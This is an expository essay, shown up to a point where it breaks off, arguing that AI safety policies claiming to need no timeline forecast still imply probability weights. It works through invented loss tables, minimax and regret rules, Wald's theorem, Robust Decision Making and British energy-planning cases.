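# Hidden probability weights in AI safety policies that claim to need no forecast

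## What is a forecast-free AI safety policy, and how could it contain probabilities?

A forecast-free AI safety policy is one that its advocates say they can justify without estimating how likely different futures are. These futures differ mainly in when transformative AI arrives and how much harm it does. Transformative AI is AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or that could take control from people if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. People in the field call an estimate of its arrival date a timeline. A careful timeline assigns probabilities to a range of dates, though many people just name a year.

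Governments and AI companies have to set budgets, laws and safeguards while forecasts of AI timelines conflict. Some writers on AI policy therefore recommend measures that they think make sense on any timeline, such as training government experts, testing AI systems and rehearsing emergencies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose making society more resilient in general. Critics answer that such measures still contain probabilities, even if nobody wrote them down. Somebody has to decide how much to spend and which dangers to rehearse, and those decisions make sense only if some futures count for more than others. A future's implied weight is the relative importance that a choice in effect gives it.

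### Why plan without a forecast?

Published AI timelines differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, had central estimates in the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. In 2022, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the AI strategy research group Forethought, lists him among the most prominent supporters of very short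 timelines.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree sharply about timelines and risk. They conclude that waiting for consensus is "not viable", because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They present this strategy as an alternative to relying on "highly uncertain predictions" about how and when transformative AI will appear. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

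The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. Disagreement is important for AI because a committee can be deeply uncertain even when every member has a confident timeline. More research may not help much. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021), which is about the use of present-day AI by public bodies, points out that policymakers are often unsure what is possible at all and where the problem begins and ends, and facts about the world do not necessarily settle those questions.

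Policy analysts traditionally estimate future conditions, find the best decision for those conditions, and then check how far the decision depends on the estimate. Robust Decision Making, a method that RAND researchers developed around the turn of the millennium, reverses the order. Analysts start with a proposed plan, run it through many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, revise it and run it again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) titled their summary of the method *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Lempert (2025) also defends it on political grounds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that under deep uncertainty, analysis based on predictions can undermine trust as well as lead to bad decisions.

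*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) applies this view to the safety policies of the leading AI developers. Mengesha argues that predict-then-act fails either because the parties cannot agree on the underlying assumptions and do nothing, or because they agree on a forecast, plan for it, and the future turns out differently. He supports this with experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avert a catastrophe. When the players were unsure where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back.

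His remedy avoids the argument about probabilities. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell one another how they would respond to it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is an advantage over a process that can't proceed until everyone agrees on a forecast.

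### The criticism

The strongest version of the criticism is that because resources are limited, a plan that does better in one future usually does worse in another. Anyone who accepts such a plan, whatever they privately believe, accepts a certain amount of extra loss in one future in return for a certain amount of protection in the other. That exchange rate works just as a ratio of probabilities would. Declining to state a forecast doesn't change the rate, but makes it harder for outsiders to check.

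Mengesha's registry is a useful example because it is a careful proposal that still has places where such weights can enter.

One way probabilities could enter is through the decision rule, which planners use to choose a plan once they have seen how each performs. Robust Decision Making favours plans that do acceptably across many futures, a standard called robust satisficing. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask what "many" means here. An analyst can't say that one plan succeeds across more futures than another without some measure of how much each group of futures counts. Because exactly one future will come true, such a measure looks very much like a probability, and a uniform one if every future counts equally. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of the method may have an answer when they compare plans across sets of probability estimates, but find the charge of bringing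 in probabilities "via the back door" harder to escape when they compare plans directly across futures.

The scenario set, the list of futures planners test a policy against, can also introduce hidden probability weights before any decision rule applies. Suppose a panel writes ten scenarios, with transformative AI arriving late in eight and early in two, and planners choose the policy that does well in the most scenarios. They have given late arrival four times the weight of early arrival, perhaps only because late scenarios were easier to write. Any future missing from the list gets no weight. Mengesha concedes that a scenario library could be too narrow or too broad, and that companies or officials could shape it to serve their own interests.

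Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money and effort on preparing for transformative AI, because even a measure with a 5% chance of helping with an invention this important would repay its cost many times over in expectation. This argument relies on that probability and on their opening assumption that there is a real possibility of transformative AI arriving within ten years. Their advice doesn't need a precise timeline, but it still needs a forecast, and they say openly that some prediction is unavoidable.

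Capability thresholds also depend on probabilities, though less obviously. These are levels of measured AI ability at which a rule or commitment takes effect, and the largest developers already use them in their safety policies. A low threshold produces false alarms, which Mengesha says erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while a high one lets harm build up unnoticed. Where to set the threshold depends on how often each mistake would happen and how much damage it would do.

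Advocates of planning without forecasts sometimes use explicit weights too. Mengesha grants that preventive investment "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", and an expected value is an average weighted by probability. Sarma and colleagues propose a framework that does not require resolving the timing question, but they advise that safety and security policies "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines", because being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. This advice may well be sound, but it gives priority to shorter timelines, and someone has to judge which timelines are plausible before following it.

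The criticism does not apply to a plan that is at least as good as every alternative in every future, because no probability weights would make another plan better. The dispute is about plans that do better than an alternative in some futures and worse in others. A small example shows how much a choice between such plans can reveal about the weights.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency must choose one of three programmes. A crash programme spends heavily at once and imposes strict rules on AI developers. A slow programme builds institutions over many years by training staff, funding research and drafting laws. A mixed programme does some of each. Transformative AI will arrive either early, before the slow programme's institutions are ready, or late. The agency assigns each combination of programme and arrival time a loss, a single number covering money, harm and forgone benefits.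 The numbers are illustrative.

| Programme | Loss if early | Loss if late | Expected loss | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 60 | 60 − 40p | above about 46% |
| Mixed | 55 | 30 | 30 + 25p | between about 31% and 46% |
| Slow | 100 | 10 | 10 + 90p | below about 31% |

Real debates show a similar pattern of losses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025) that he had so far recommended only "no regret" actions, which supporters consider worth taking whichever future comes about. His examples included independent testing of AI systems and better monitoring of the economy, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. He thought these would almost certainly be insufficient if it came by 2026 or 2027. Stronger steps, such as extreme security inside AI companies or compulsory testing before release, would help in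 that case, but on a long timeline they would slow progress and could provoke a backlash. Slow methods are worth more on long timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of outreach to school and university students, which is worth much less if the decisive year is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045.

Expected loss is the average of an option's losses across futures, each multiplied by that future's probability. Let p be the probability of "early", so that "late" has probability 1 − p. The crash programme has an expected loss of 20p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 40p, and the same method gives the other two formulas in the table. At p = 20%, the expected losses are 52 for the crash programme, 35 for the mixed one and 28 for the slow one, so slow institution-building is best. At 40% they are 44, 40 and 46, and the mixed programme is best. At 60% they are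 36, 45 and 64, and the crash programme is best.

The ranking changes somewhere between these values. A switching probability is the probability at which one option stops being better than another. Slow and mixed have equal expected losses when 10 + 90p = 30 + 25p, so 65p = 20 and p is about 31%. For mixed and crash, 30 + 25p = 60 − 40p, so 65p = 30 and p is about 46%.

Treating the mixed programme as insurance gives the same result. Compared with the slow programme, it does 20 worse if transformative AI comes late and 45 better if it comes early. If p is the probability that it comes early, the insurance is worthwhile when 45p exceeds 20(1 − p), which again means when p is above 31%.

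Suppose the agency picks the mixed programme and says it took the moderate course because nobody can forecast AI. If it accepts the losses in the table and wants the lowest expected loss, its choice makes sense only if it puts the probability of "early", p, between about 31% and 46%. The moderate course therefore depends on a forecast, and few people in the actual dispute may hold it. Someone who shares Amodei's timeline would probably put p well above 46% and want the crash programme, while someone who takes 2047 as the central date could easily put it below 31% and want the slow one.

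A compromise is not always the best choice for some value of p. An exact half-and-half blend of the crash and slow programmes would lose 60 in the early future and 35 in the late one, and it would not beat both programmes at any value of p. The mixed programme is best for a band of p values only because it loses 5 points less than that blend in each future, as it might if the first steps of each programme achieve more than the later ones.

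The switching probabilities depend on the losses. If slow institution-building would lose 200 in the early case instead of 100, the mixed programme overtakes it when p is about 12% instead of 31%. An agency that picks the mixed programme might therefore think early arrival is fairly likely, or that it is unlikely but would be very damaging, and the choice alone is not enough to tell which. The agency might also have used a rule that does not use p, such as robust satisficing or a comparison of regrets (how far each option falls short of the best one in each future).

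This dependence on losses is also the best defence of Sarma and colleagues' advice to assume short timelines in security policy. Where preparation is cheap and being unprepared is disastrous, the switching probability is so low that almost everyone's estimate of p is above it, so people can agree on the policy without agreeing on p. This defence depends on the loss estimates being right, though. Sarma and colleagues also record the objection that an appeal to unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending if taken to extremes.

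Practitioners of Robust Decision Making have drawn such boundaries themselves. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two together. They simulated each policy in a model economy under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then mapped which policy performed best for different values of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and the other for an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable to the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government that accepted their model and still chose the tax alone would in effect be treating at least one of those probabilities as small.

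## Do decision rules without probabilities still imply some?

The agency in the example could reply that it never calculated an expected loss. Decision theorists have devised rules that need only the losses, and planners who can't agree on probabilities use them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. All three programmes pass this test. The crash programme is best if transformative AI comes early, the slow one is best if it comes late, and the mixed one beats the slow one in the early future and the crash one in the late future. The test doesn't settle the choice among such options, which is the hard part.

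Each rule's choice can be compared with that of a forecaster who assigns a probability p to early arrival and picks the programme with the lowest expected loss. If a rule leads the agency to a programme that such a forecaster would also pick for some value of p, the agency is acting as if it held that p, whether or not anyone there believes it.

### Worst loss and worst regret

Under the minimax rule, the agency picks the programme with the smallest worst-case loss. Minimax regret does the same with regrets instead of losses. If transformative AI comes early, the smallest available loss is 20, so the mixed programme's regret is 55 − 20 = 35. If it comes late, the smallest available loss is 10, so the mixed programme's regret is 30 − 10 = 20.

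| Programme | Loss if early | Loss if late | Worst loss | Regret if early | Regret if late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Mixed | 55 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| Slow | 100 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Both rules lead to the mixed programme, and so would any p between about 31% and 46%. An outsider who saw only the choice could not tell which method the agency had used.

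But the two rules often disagree. Suppose early arrival also brings 50 points of harm that no programme can prevent. The early losses become 70, 105 and 150, and the crash programme now has the smallest worst loss. The programmes' relative merits haven't changed, because the extra 50 applies to all of them. It cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, so the regrets and a forecaster's ranking stay the same.

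In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) say that planners prefer minimax regret to minimax mainly because minimax can give too much weight to one disaster scenario. If every option does badly in that scenario, minimax can choose the one that does slightly better there, even if this gives up large gains in other scenarios. They also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax and 0.329 under minimax regret, a small advantage for minimax regret.

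Minimax can also be understood as extreme aversion to risk. Anderson and Zachary consider a forecaster who minds large losses much more than small ones. As that aversion grows without limit, the worst future comes to dominate the calculation, however unlikely it is, provided its probability isn't zero. So an agency that follows minimax may have no particular p, but it has a very unusual attitude to risk, which few governments would accept if asked directly.

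Such rules appeal to public bodies because a planning decision can determine whether a firm succeeds or fails, and a fixed procedure protects officials from suspicion of favouritism. AI regulators would be in the same position.

### Wald's theorem and the least favourable probability

In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald called minimax "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" for people who have no probabilities (quoted in Charles Manski, *Econometrics For Decision Making*, 2019). But Wald also proved a theorem that makes it harder to claim that such rules involve no probabilities.

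In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many futures and that people can blend options in any proportion. If an option passes the test at the start of this section, meaning no alternative is at least as good in every future and better in one, then it has the lowest expected loss under some set of probabilities for the futures. With infinitely many futures, and given some further technical conditions, this result may hold only in the limit of a sequence of such sets.

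A graph shows why, with the loss if early on the horizontal axis and the loss if late on the vertical axis. Each programme is a point, and blends of two programmes lie on the straight line between their points. The best available blends form a boundary that runs from crash (20, 60) through mixed (55, 30) to slow (100, 10). For a forecaster, points with equal expected loss lie on a straight line that slopes down with steepness p/(1 − p), the odds of early arrival. The forecaster slides this line towards the origin until it only just touches the boundary, and picks that point. Because the boundary bulges towards the origin, each point on it has such a line touching it.

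The boundary drops 30 for every 35 across between the crash and mixed programmes, and 20 for every 45 across between the mixed and slow programmes. These slopes are the odds at the two switching probabilities, about 46% and 31%. A line with a steepness between the two slopes touches the boundary only at the mixed programme.

Now suppose the agency can blend programmes and wants to minimise its worst regret. It can do better than the mixed programme alone by combining it with the crash programme. Let a be the crash programme's share and 1 − a the mixed programme's share.

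- Regret if early is 35(1 − a).
- Regret if late is 50a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 30a.

Increasing a lowers the early regret and raises the late one, so the worst regret is smallest where the two are equal, which is when 65a = 15, or a is about 23%. The agency then takes 23% of the crash programme and 77% of the mixed one. Its regret is about 27 in either future, whereas the mixed programme alone has a worst regret of 35. Adding any of the slow programme would increase the worst regret.

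This blend lies on the boundary between crash and mixed, so it minimises expected regret only when p is about 46%. Statisticians call this the least favourable probability, because even a forecaster who picks the best option for each p expects the most regret here. The slow programme has an expected regret of only 8 at p = 10%, and the crash programme has one of 5 at p = 90%, but at 46% no programme or blend does better than 27.

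So the agency that minimises its worst regret acts as if early arrival had a 46% chance. That figure comes entirely from the losses and reflects no evidence about AI. If the crash programme's late loss fell from 60 to 50, perhaps because its rules turned out cheaper to obey, the least favourable probability would fall from 46% to 36%, whereas a forecaster's probability would stay the same because nobody had learned anything about timing.

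The 46% doesn't determine the blend either, because a forecaster with that p is indifferent between crash, mixed and every blend of the two. An agency that minimised its worst loss would choose a blend of about 38% crash and 62% mixed, and the matching p would again be 46%.

Wald's theorem fails when the agency cannot blend packages. Suppose it has only three fixed packages, and the mixed one is badly designed and loses 65 early and 38 late. Its regrets are 45 and 28. The agency picks it because its worst regret, 45, is lower than the crash programme's 50 and the slow programme's 80. But no value of p would lead a forecaster to pick it, because it beats the slow programme only when p is above about 44% and the crash programme only when p is below about 33%.

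Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios. Option x costs 4, 3 and 3 in scenarios A, B and C, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax and minimax regret both choose x, because its highest cost and highest regret are both 4, while those of y and z are 5. A forecaster would prefer x to z only if scenarios B and C together had a probability of at most a quarter. But y would then have a much lower expected cost than x, so no set of probabilities would lead a forecaster to choose x. Anderson and Zachary also report that Shapiro and Kleywegt proved in 2002 that a minimax choice matches some set of probabilities when the options form a continuous range and the costs are convex.

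So the critics are wrong if they mean that every choice between a few fixed options implies a probability. This doesn't help the agency much, because whatever p is, the badly designed package has an expected loss at least 3.8 points higher than the best alternative. It remains an option only because the agency cannot split its budget. Even the half-and-half blend of crash and slow from the first section, with losses of 60 and 35, is better in both futures. Real AI policies can often be split or scaled, since a government can hire more or fewer evaluators, but some can't, such as a law that requires licences for training large models.

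### How an option nobody picks can change the choice

Regret depends on the best available option in each future, so adding an option can change it. Suppose an official proposes a moratorium on training more capable AI systems. If transformative AI would otherwise have come early, the moratorium loses 0. If it would have come late, the moratorium loses 90 because it gives up years of benefits for little gain.

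| Programme | Regret if early | Regret if late | Worst regret | Best for a forecaster when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 0 | 80 | 80 | above 60% |
| Crash | 20 | 50 | 50 | between about 46% and 60% |
| Mixed | 55 | 20 | 55 | between about 31% and 46% |
| Slow | 100 | 0 | 100 | below about 31% |

The agency rejects the moratorium, whose worst regret is 80. But the proposal has raised the mixed programme's early regret from 35 to 55, so the crash programme now has the smallest worst regret. The agency had been acting as if p lay between 31% and 46%, and now acts as if it lay between 46% and 60%. A forecaster with p = 40% would choose the mixed programme both before and after the proposal, as would an agency that minimised its worst loss.

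If the agency can blend programmes, an option that it doesn't use raises the crash programme's share of the best blend from 23% to 54%, even though the implied probability stays at 46%.

Decision theorists say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this criticism of minimax regret in 1954. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the best one in at least one scenario, somebody can usually make it the regret choice by adding another option with suitable costs. In the example, adding a fourth option that lost 110 early and gained 60 late would make the slow programme the regret choice, even though no forecaster with those four options would choose the slow programme. The rule can also produce circular preferences. In another of their examples, which compares two options at a time, y beats x, z beats y, and x beats z.

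An advocate of the crash programme could exploit this by pushing for a moratorium to be on the list, knowing that the agency will reject it. This matters in AI policy because there is no natural list of options. Whether a moratorium counts as a serious proposal is a political dispute, and a rule that needs no probabilities makes the spending decision depend on the outcome.

Combining decisions can have a similar effect. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical, independent projects. Each costs 3 in scenario A if it goes ahead and saves 4 in scenario B. Under the regret rule, each project should go ahead when considered alone, because its worst regret is 3, compared with 4 for doing nothing. When the projects are considered together, the worst regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one. Officials following the rule would therefore approve both projects if they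 considered them separately, but only one if they considered them together. A forecaster would approve both or neither, except when B has a probability of exactly 3/7.

Anderson and Zachary prove that planners can keep regret and remove the menu effect only by using weights that work as probabilities. Suppose an agency ranks at least three options with a formula that combines their regrets, and changing one option never changes the ranking of any two others. If a third option becomes the best in some future and then improves further, the other two gain the same amount of regret in that future. Their ranking must stay the same whatever that amount is, so it can depend only on the difference between their regrets in each future. Any continuous formula that meets this condition, and in which more regret never improves an option's rank, must rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets, with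 a fixed weight for each future. Scaled to add up to 1, those weights are probabilities, and the option with the lowest expected regret also has the lowest expected loss.

Manski doesn't accept that the menu effect discredits the rule. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* he argues that when there is only one minimax regret choice, no alternative is at least as good in every future and better in some. Such a rule does not lead people to plainly bad options, so he sees no sound reason to dismiss it for breaking an axiom. The economist Jörg Stoye has also found eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, two of them weaker versions of the independence requirement. People who find those axioms more reasonable than the ones behind expected loss can use the rule consistently. This is a fair defence of the rule for a private decision-maker whose options are fixed, but it is less convincing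 for a public agency, because interested parties help to write its list of options.

### Least worst regret in British energy planning

British electricity planners have used minimax regret for years under the name "least worst regret", which shows how it works in practice. Each year the system operator advises the government on how much generating capacity to secure for a winter several years ahead. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reworked the 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. The analysis used 19 scenarios, with assumed costs of £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand and £49,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity.

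The regret rule gave 47.8 gigawatts. Zachary showed that two of the 19 scenarios determined this figure, one with low demand and one with a cold winter. Both were minor variants of the operator's main scenarios. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. He proved that two scenarios are always enough to determine the answer when the decision is about a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, meaning that each further step away from the best amount adds at least as much cost as the step before.

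He also asked which probabilities would lead a forecaster to recommend the same capacity. If only the two extreme scenarios were possible, they would be 0.68 for low demand and 0.32 for the cold winter. Many other sets of probabilities over the 19 scenarios give the same capacity, so the recommendation does not imply one particular forecast.

Zachary derived a formula for a simplified version of the problem, in which the cost in scenario i is bᵢe^(−λx) + cx. Here x is the capacity, c is its price, λ is how fast extra capacity reduces the expected shortage, and bᵢ is how severe the shortage risk is in that scenario. Minimizing expected cost gives the same capacity as the regret rule exactly when the probability-weighted average of the bᵢ equals (b_max − b_min)/(ln b_max − ln b_min). If the riskiest scenario has ten times the shortage risk of the safest, that average must be about 3.9 times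 the lowest value. If those are the only two scenarios, the riskier one has an implied probability of about 32%, so treating the scenarios evenly in the regret calculation doesn't mean giving them equal probabilities.

Some of Zachary's results favour the rule. Equal probabilities for the operator's five main scenarios would have led to 47.7 gigawatts, and equal probabilities for all 19 to 48.0. Both figures are close enough to the rule's that the differences are negligible beside the other uncertainties. He attributes the agreement to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced and having regret curves of similar shape. Nobody can assume that of AI scenarios, where the gap between an early and a late future may be enormous.

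In 2020 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, commissioned *Decision making for future energy systems*, a review by Dent, French and Zachary. They were "very uncomfortable" with the common belief that least worst regret is objective, since the result depends on which extreme scenarios the analysts include. They add that planners' beliefs about likelihood often influence that choice. They also worry that the few scenarios that decide the result may leave out risks that appear in the others, and that officials may then forget those risks when they carry out the plan.

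They also object that the regret rule assumes losses are comparable across scenarios, which is doubtful if society and its values change dramatically in some of them. This objection is particularly relevant to AI, since a loss of 20 in a world with transformative AI may not mean the same as a loss of 20 in a world without it. But expected loss depends on the same assumption, as the three authors acknowledge, so the objection does not favor forecasting over the regret rule.

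In February 2025, consultants and academics advised Britain's National Energy System Operator to stop using least worst regret for its Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). Three of the academics, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), call the rule's objectivity "illusory" in *CSNP*. They also reject a version in which planners multiply each scenario's regret by a weight before looking for the worst one. Those weights look like probabilities but don't work like them. In the AI example, weights of 25% for early and 75% for late reduce the worst regrets to 37.5 for crash, 15 for mixed and 20 for slow, so the agency picks the mixed programme. A forecaster with p = 25% would pick the slow one. An agency that publishes its weights therefore hasn't published the probabilities that its decision implies.

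The project's main report, by Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, tested least worst regret on five possible network upgrades, which can be combined in 32 ways. The rule favoured building all five. When the team raised the cost of that combination by £10 million (0.04%) in one of four scenarios, the rule dropped one of the upgrades. Any method has tipping points, and the result of the team's preferred alternative changed too, but unlike least worst regret, that method also showed how close the decision was.

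Least worst regret is still the operator's usual criterion, according to the Panel of Technical Experts' report on capacity (2026). The panel supports adding a risk premium to the result, as the operator first did in 2025. It calls the premium "ad hoc" and says it became necessary because the analysis now uses fewer scenarios. Choosing a premium means deciding how much extra protection against a shortage is worth paying for, which is close to the judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

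### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making usually uses robust satisficing rather than minimizing the worst regret. David Robalino and Robert Lempert's carbon tax study, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, shows how the process works.

Robalino and Lempert first built a simulated economy of households and firms with varied preferences. The energy choices these households and firms make affect economic growth and the climate, which then influence what everyone does later. Robalino and Lempert then chose the three strategies to compare: the tax, the subsidy and the two together.

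Next they set limits on the model's inputs. Some were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. For others they could give only a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the number that expresses how strongly energy costs affect growth. There were far too many possible combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 to represent the rest. They also identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those across the 1,611 combinations, and held the others at their average values.

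The model then gave a result for each strategy in each simulated future, and the researchers calculated each strategy's regret in each future. They were looking for a strategy with low regret across all the futures. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only after this, to draw the map described in the first section. The last step is to search the full range of inputs for cases in which the favoured strategy fails, and to use them to revise the strategy or the set of futures.

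One advantage of this procedure over a single forecast is that it tells officials which facts about the economy would make a subsidy worth adding. They can investigate those facts without first agreeing on how likely they are. An AI agency could do the same for its slow programme by finding out how long it takes to train staff and how much damage would occur before they were ready.

But the method needs a standard for "good enough", and its developers usually define this as small regret, which brings back the menu effect. Suppose the agency accepts any regret up to 40. The mixed programme, with regrets of 35 and 20, is the only one that passes in both futures. Adding the moratorium to the list raises the mixed programme's early regret to 55, and then no programme passes in both.

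Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard that does not depend on the other options. If the agency accepts any loss up to 55, the mixed programme passes in both futures, whether or not the moratorium is an option. They think a fixed standard also fits catastrophes better. Runaway warming that was about to make the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it were too late to prevent and regret was therefore zero.

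### Does "more futures" need a probability?

With a limit of 55, the agency doesn't need to weigh the two futures, because one programme is acceptable in both. If it lowers the limit to 50, the crash programme is acceptable only if transformative AI comes early, and the mixed and slow programmes only if it comes late. Each programme is then acceptable in one of the two futures, so the agency has to decide how much weight to give each future before it can call one programme more robust than another. If it wants the best chance of an acceptable result, it should choose the crash programme when p is above 50% and one of the others when p is below 50%.

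The same problem arises with 1,611 futures, or with any set of futures in which no plan always succeeds. Suppose planners give each future a weight, equal or unequal, and the weights add up to 1. Choosing the plan with the largest total weight across the futures where it succeeds is then the same as maximising expected value, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that earlier writers on robustness said this openly. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta studied planning problems in which a first decision rules out some later plans. They measured a decision's robustness by the share of acceptable later plans it leaves open, and noted that this is equivalent to treating all the possibilities as equally likely and again scoring anything acceptable as 1 and anything else as 0.

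Martin Starr's domain criterion, which Lempert has named as an inspiration for robust satisficing, gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities. Starr proposed in 1966 that a planner should choose the option that is best under the largest share of these sets, which he thought was safer than relying on any one set. In the AI example, the crash programme is best for all values of p above about 46%, so it gets 54% of the range, compared with 31% for the slow programme and 15% for the mixed programme. The planner would therefore choose the crash programme without naming a p, but only because every value between 0 and 100% counted equally. If the agency ruled out values above 50%, the slow programme would be chosen by a wide margin.

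Palmer and colleagues recommended a very similar method for the British network. They tried a wide range of probability combinations for their four scenarios and reported the share in which each plan was cheapest on average. In their original example, building all five upgrades was best in 99.4% of combinations. After the small cost increase, the leading plan was best in only 57%, but that share rose to 84% when they assumed a probability of at least 40% for one scenario. They call these percentages "confidence", which is misleading because they are not the probability that a plan will turn out best. The method is still useful for seeing how much a decision depends on disputed probabilities, provided that readers know the percentages count combinations of probabilities.

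Mogensen and Thorstad reach the problem by asking why robustness is attractive. The main argument for it is that a policy that looks best on someone's best guess may look terrible on other estimates that the evidence also allows. They agree, but note that the same objection applies to other rules. One permits any option that is best under at least one admissible estimate, and another judges each option only by its worst expected result. Under both rules, one or two extreme estimates can determine the choice, however many others favor a different option. To object to this, a planner has to be able to say that an option does badly on more of the estimates, which requires some measure of how large each group of estimates is.

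If that measure is a probability over probabilities, then by an old argument of Savage's, the planner can average it to get an ordinary probability. Giving equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 100% produces an average of 50%, and giving equal weight to every value from 0 to 50% produces 25%. The planner would then have a definite p after all, despite having used the method because the evidence didn't support one.

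Mogensen and Thorstad offer defenders a possible reply. A measure is a probability only if it covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and a set of probability estimates need not contain exactly one true estimate. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, hold that when the evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person should have an imprecise opinion. On this view the whole set represents what the evidence supports, and no single estimate in it is the correct one. Counting the estimates that favour a plan would then resemble counting votes on a committee, where giving each member one vote doesn't imply that exactly one member is right or that all are equally likely to be.

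Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison with voting to explain why "good enough" might be a better test than "best". Starr's criterion resembles an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of the estimates favour a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone. If the combined policy is listed in two versions, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters choose every candidate they find acceptable, so both versions can keep their support. This only works if the standard of acceptability is fixed. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting systems might do better than both.

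The committee reply seems reasonable for people who think that no estimate is correct. But as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, writers on Robust Decision Making tend to call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one set is correct and nobody knows which. If so, exactly one member of the committee is right, and the reply fails.

It also doesn't help when planners count futures directly, as they more often do, because exactly one future will come about, so Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to evade in that case. A planner could insist that the weights express how important it is to prepare for each future, not how likely that future is. But then the planner has to explain why an almost impossible future should count as much as one that is quite likely.

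Lempert answers that the method is a tool for framing problems and was never meant to make the choice. It reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs and leaves decision-makers to think about them. He and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that it "does not determine the best strategy". Mogensen and Thorstad accept this, but they reply that Lempert has recommended robustness and satisficing as particularly appropriate criteria under deep uncertainty, and that this recommendation needs a defence. That defence can't yet rest on a record of success, because the policies play out over decades.

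Lempert's answer does rebut the charge that the method contains a hidden forecast. An analyst could give the AI agency the loss table and the switching probabilities of 31% and 46% without any view about p. Dent and colleagues, in their review for Ofgem, similarly conclude that the difference between Robust Decision Making and more traditional analysis is largely one of emphasis. But the agency still has to choose a programme. If it chooses the mixed one and cites the analysis as proof that no forecast was necessary, it is making a claim that the analysis doesn't contain.

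## How does the choice of scenarios weight the future?

The agency's loss table has only two futures, early and late. A real planning exercise might have four scenarios or 40,000, and whoever draws up the list influences the decision before anyone applies a decision rule. They can leave out a future, include several versions of the same one, or set how widely each uncertain quantity can vary.

### Leaving a future out, or adding one

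Suppose the agency's panel omits early arrival, perhaps because it sounds like science fiction. The slow programme then has the smallest loss in the only future left, so every rule in the previous section would choose it. A forecaster would make the same choice at any p below about 31%. The omission does no harm if the panel thinks early arrival is that unlikely, but a panel can drop a future without discussing how likely it is.

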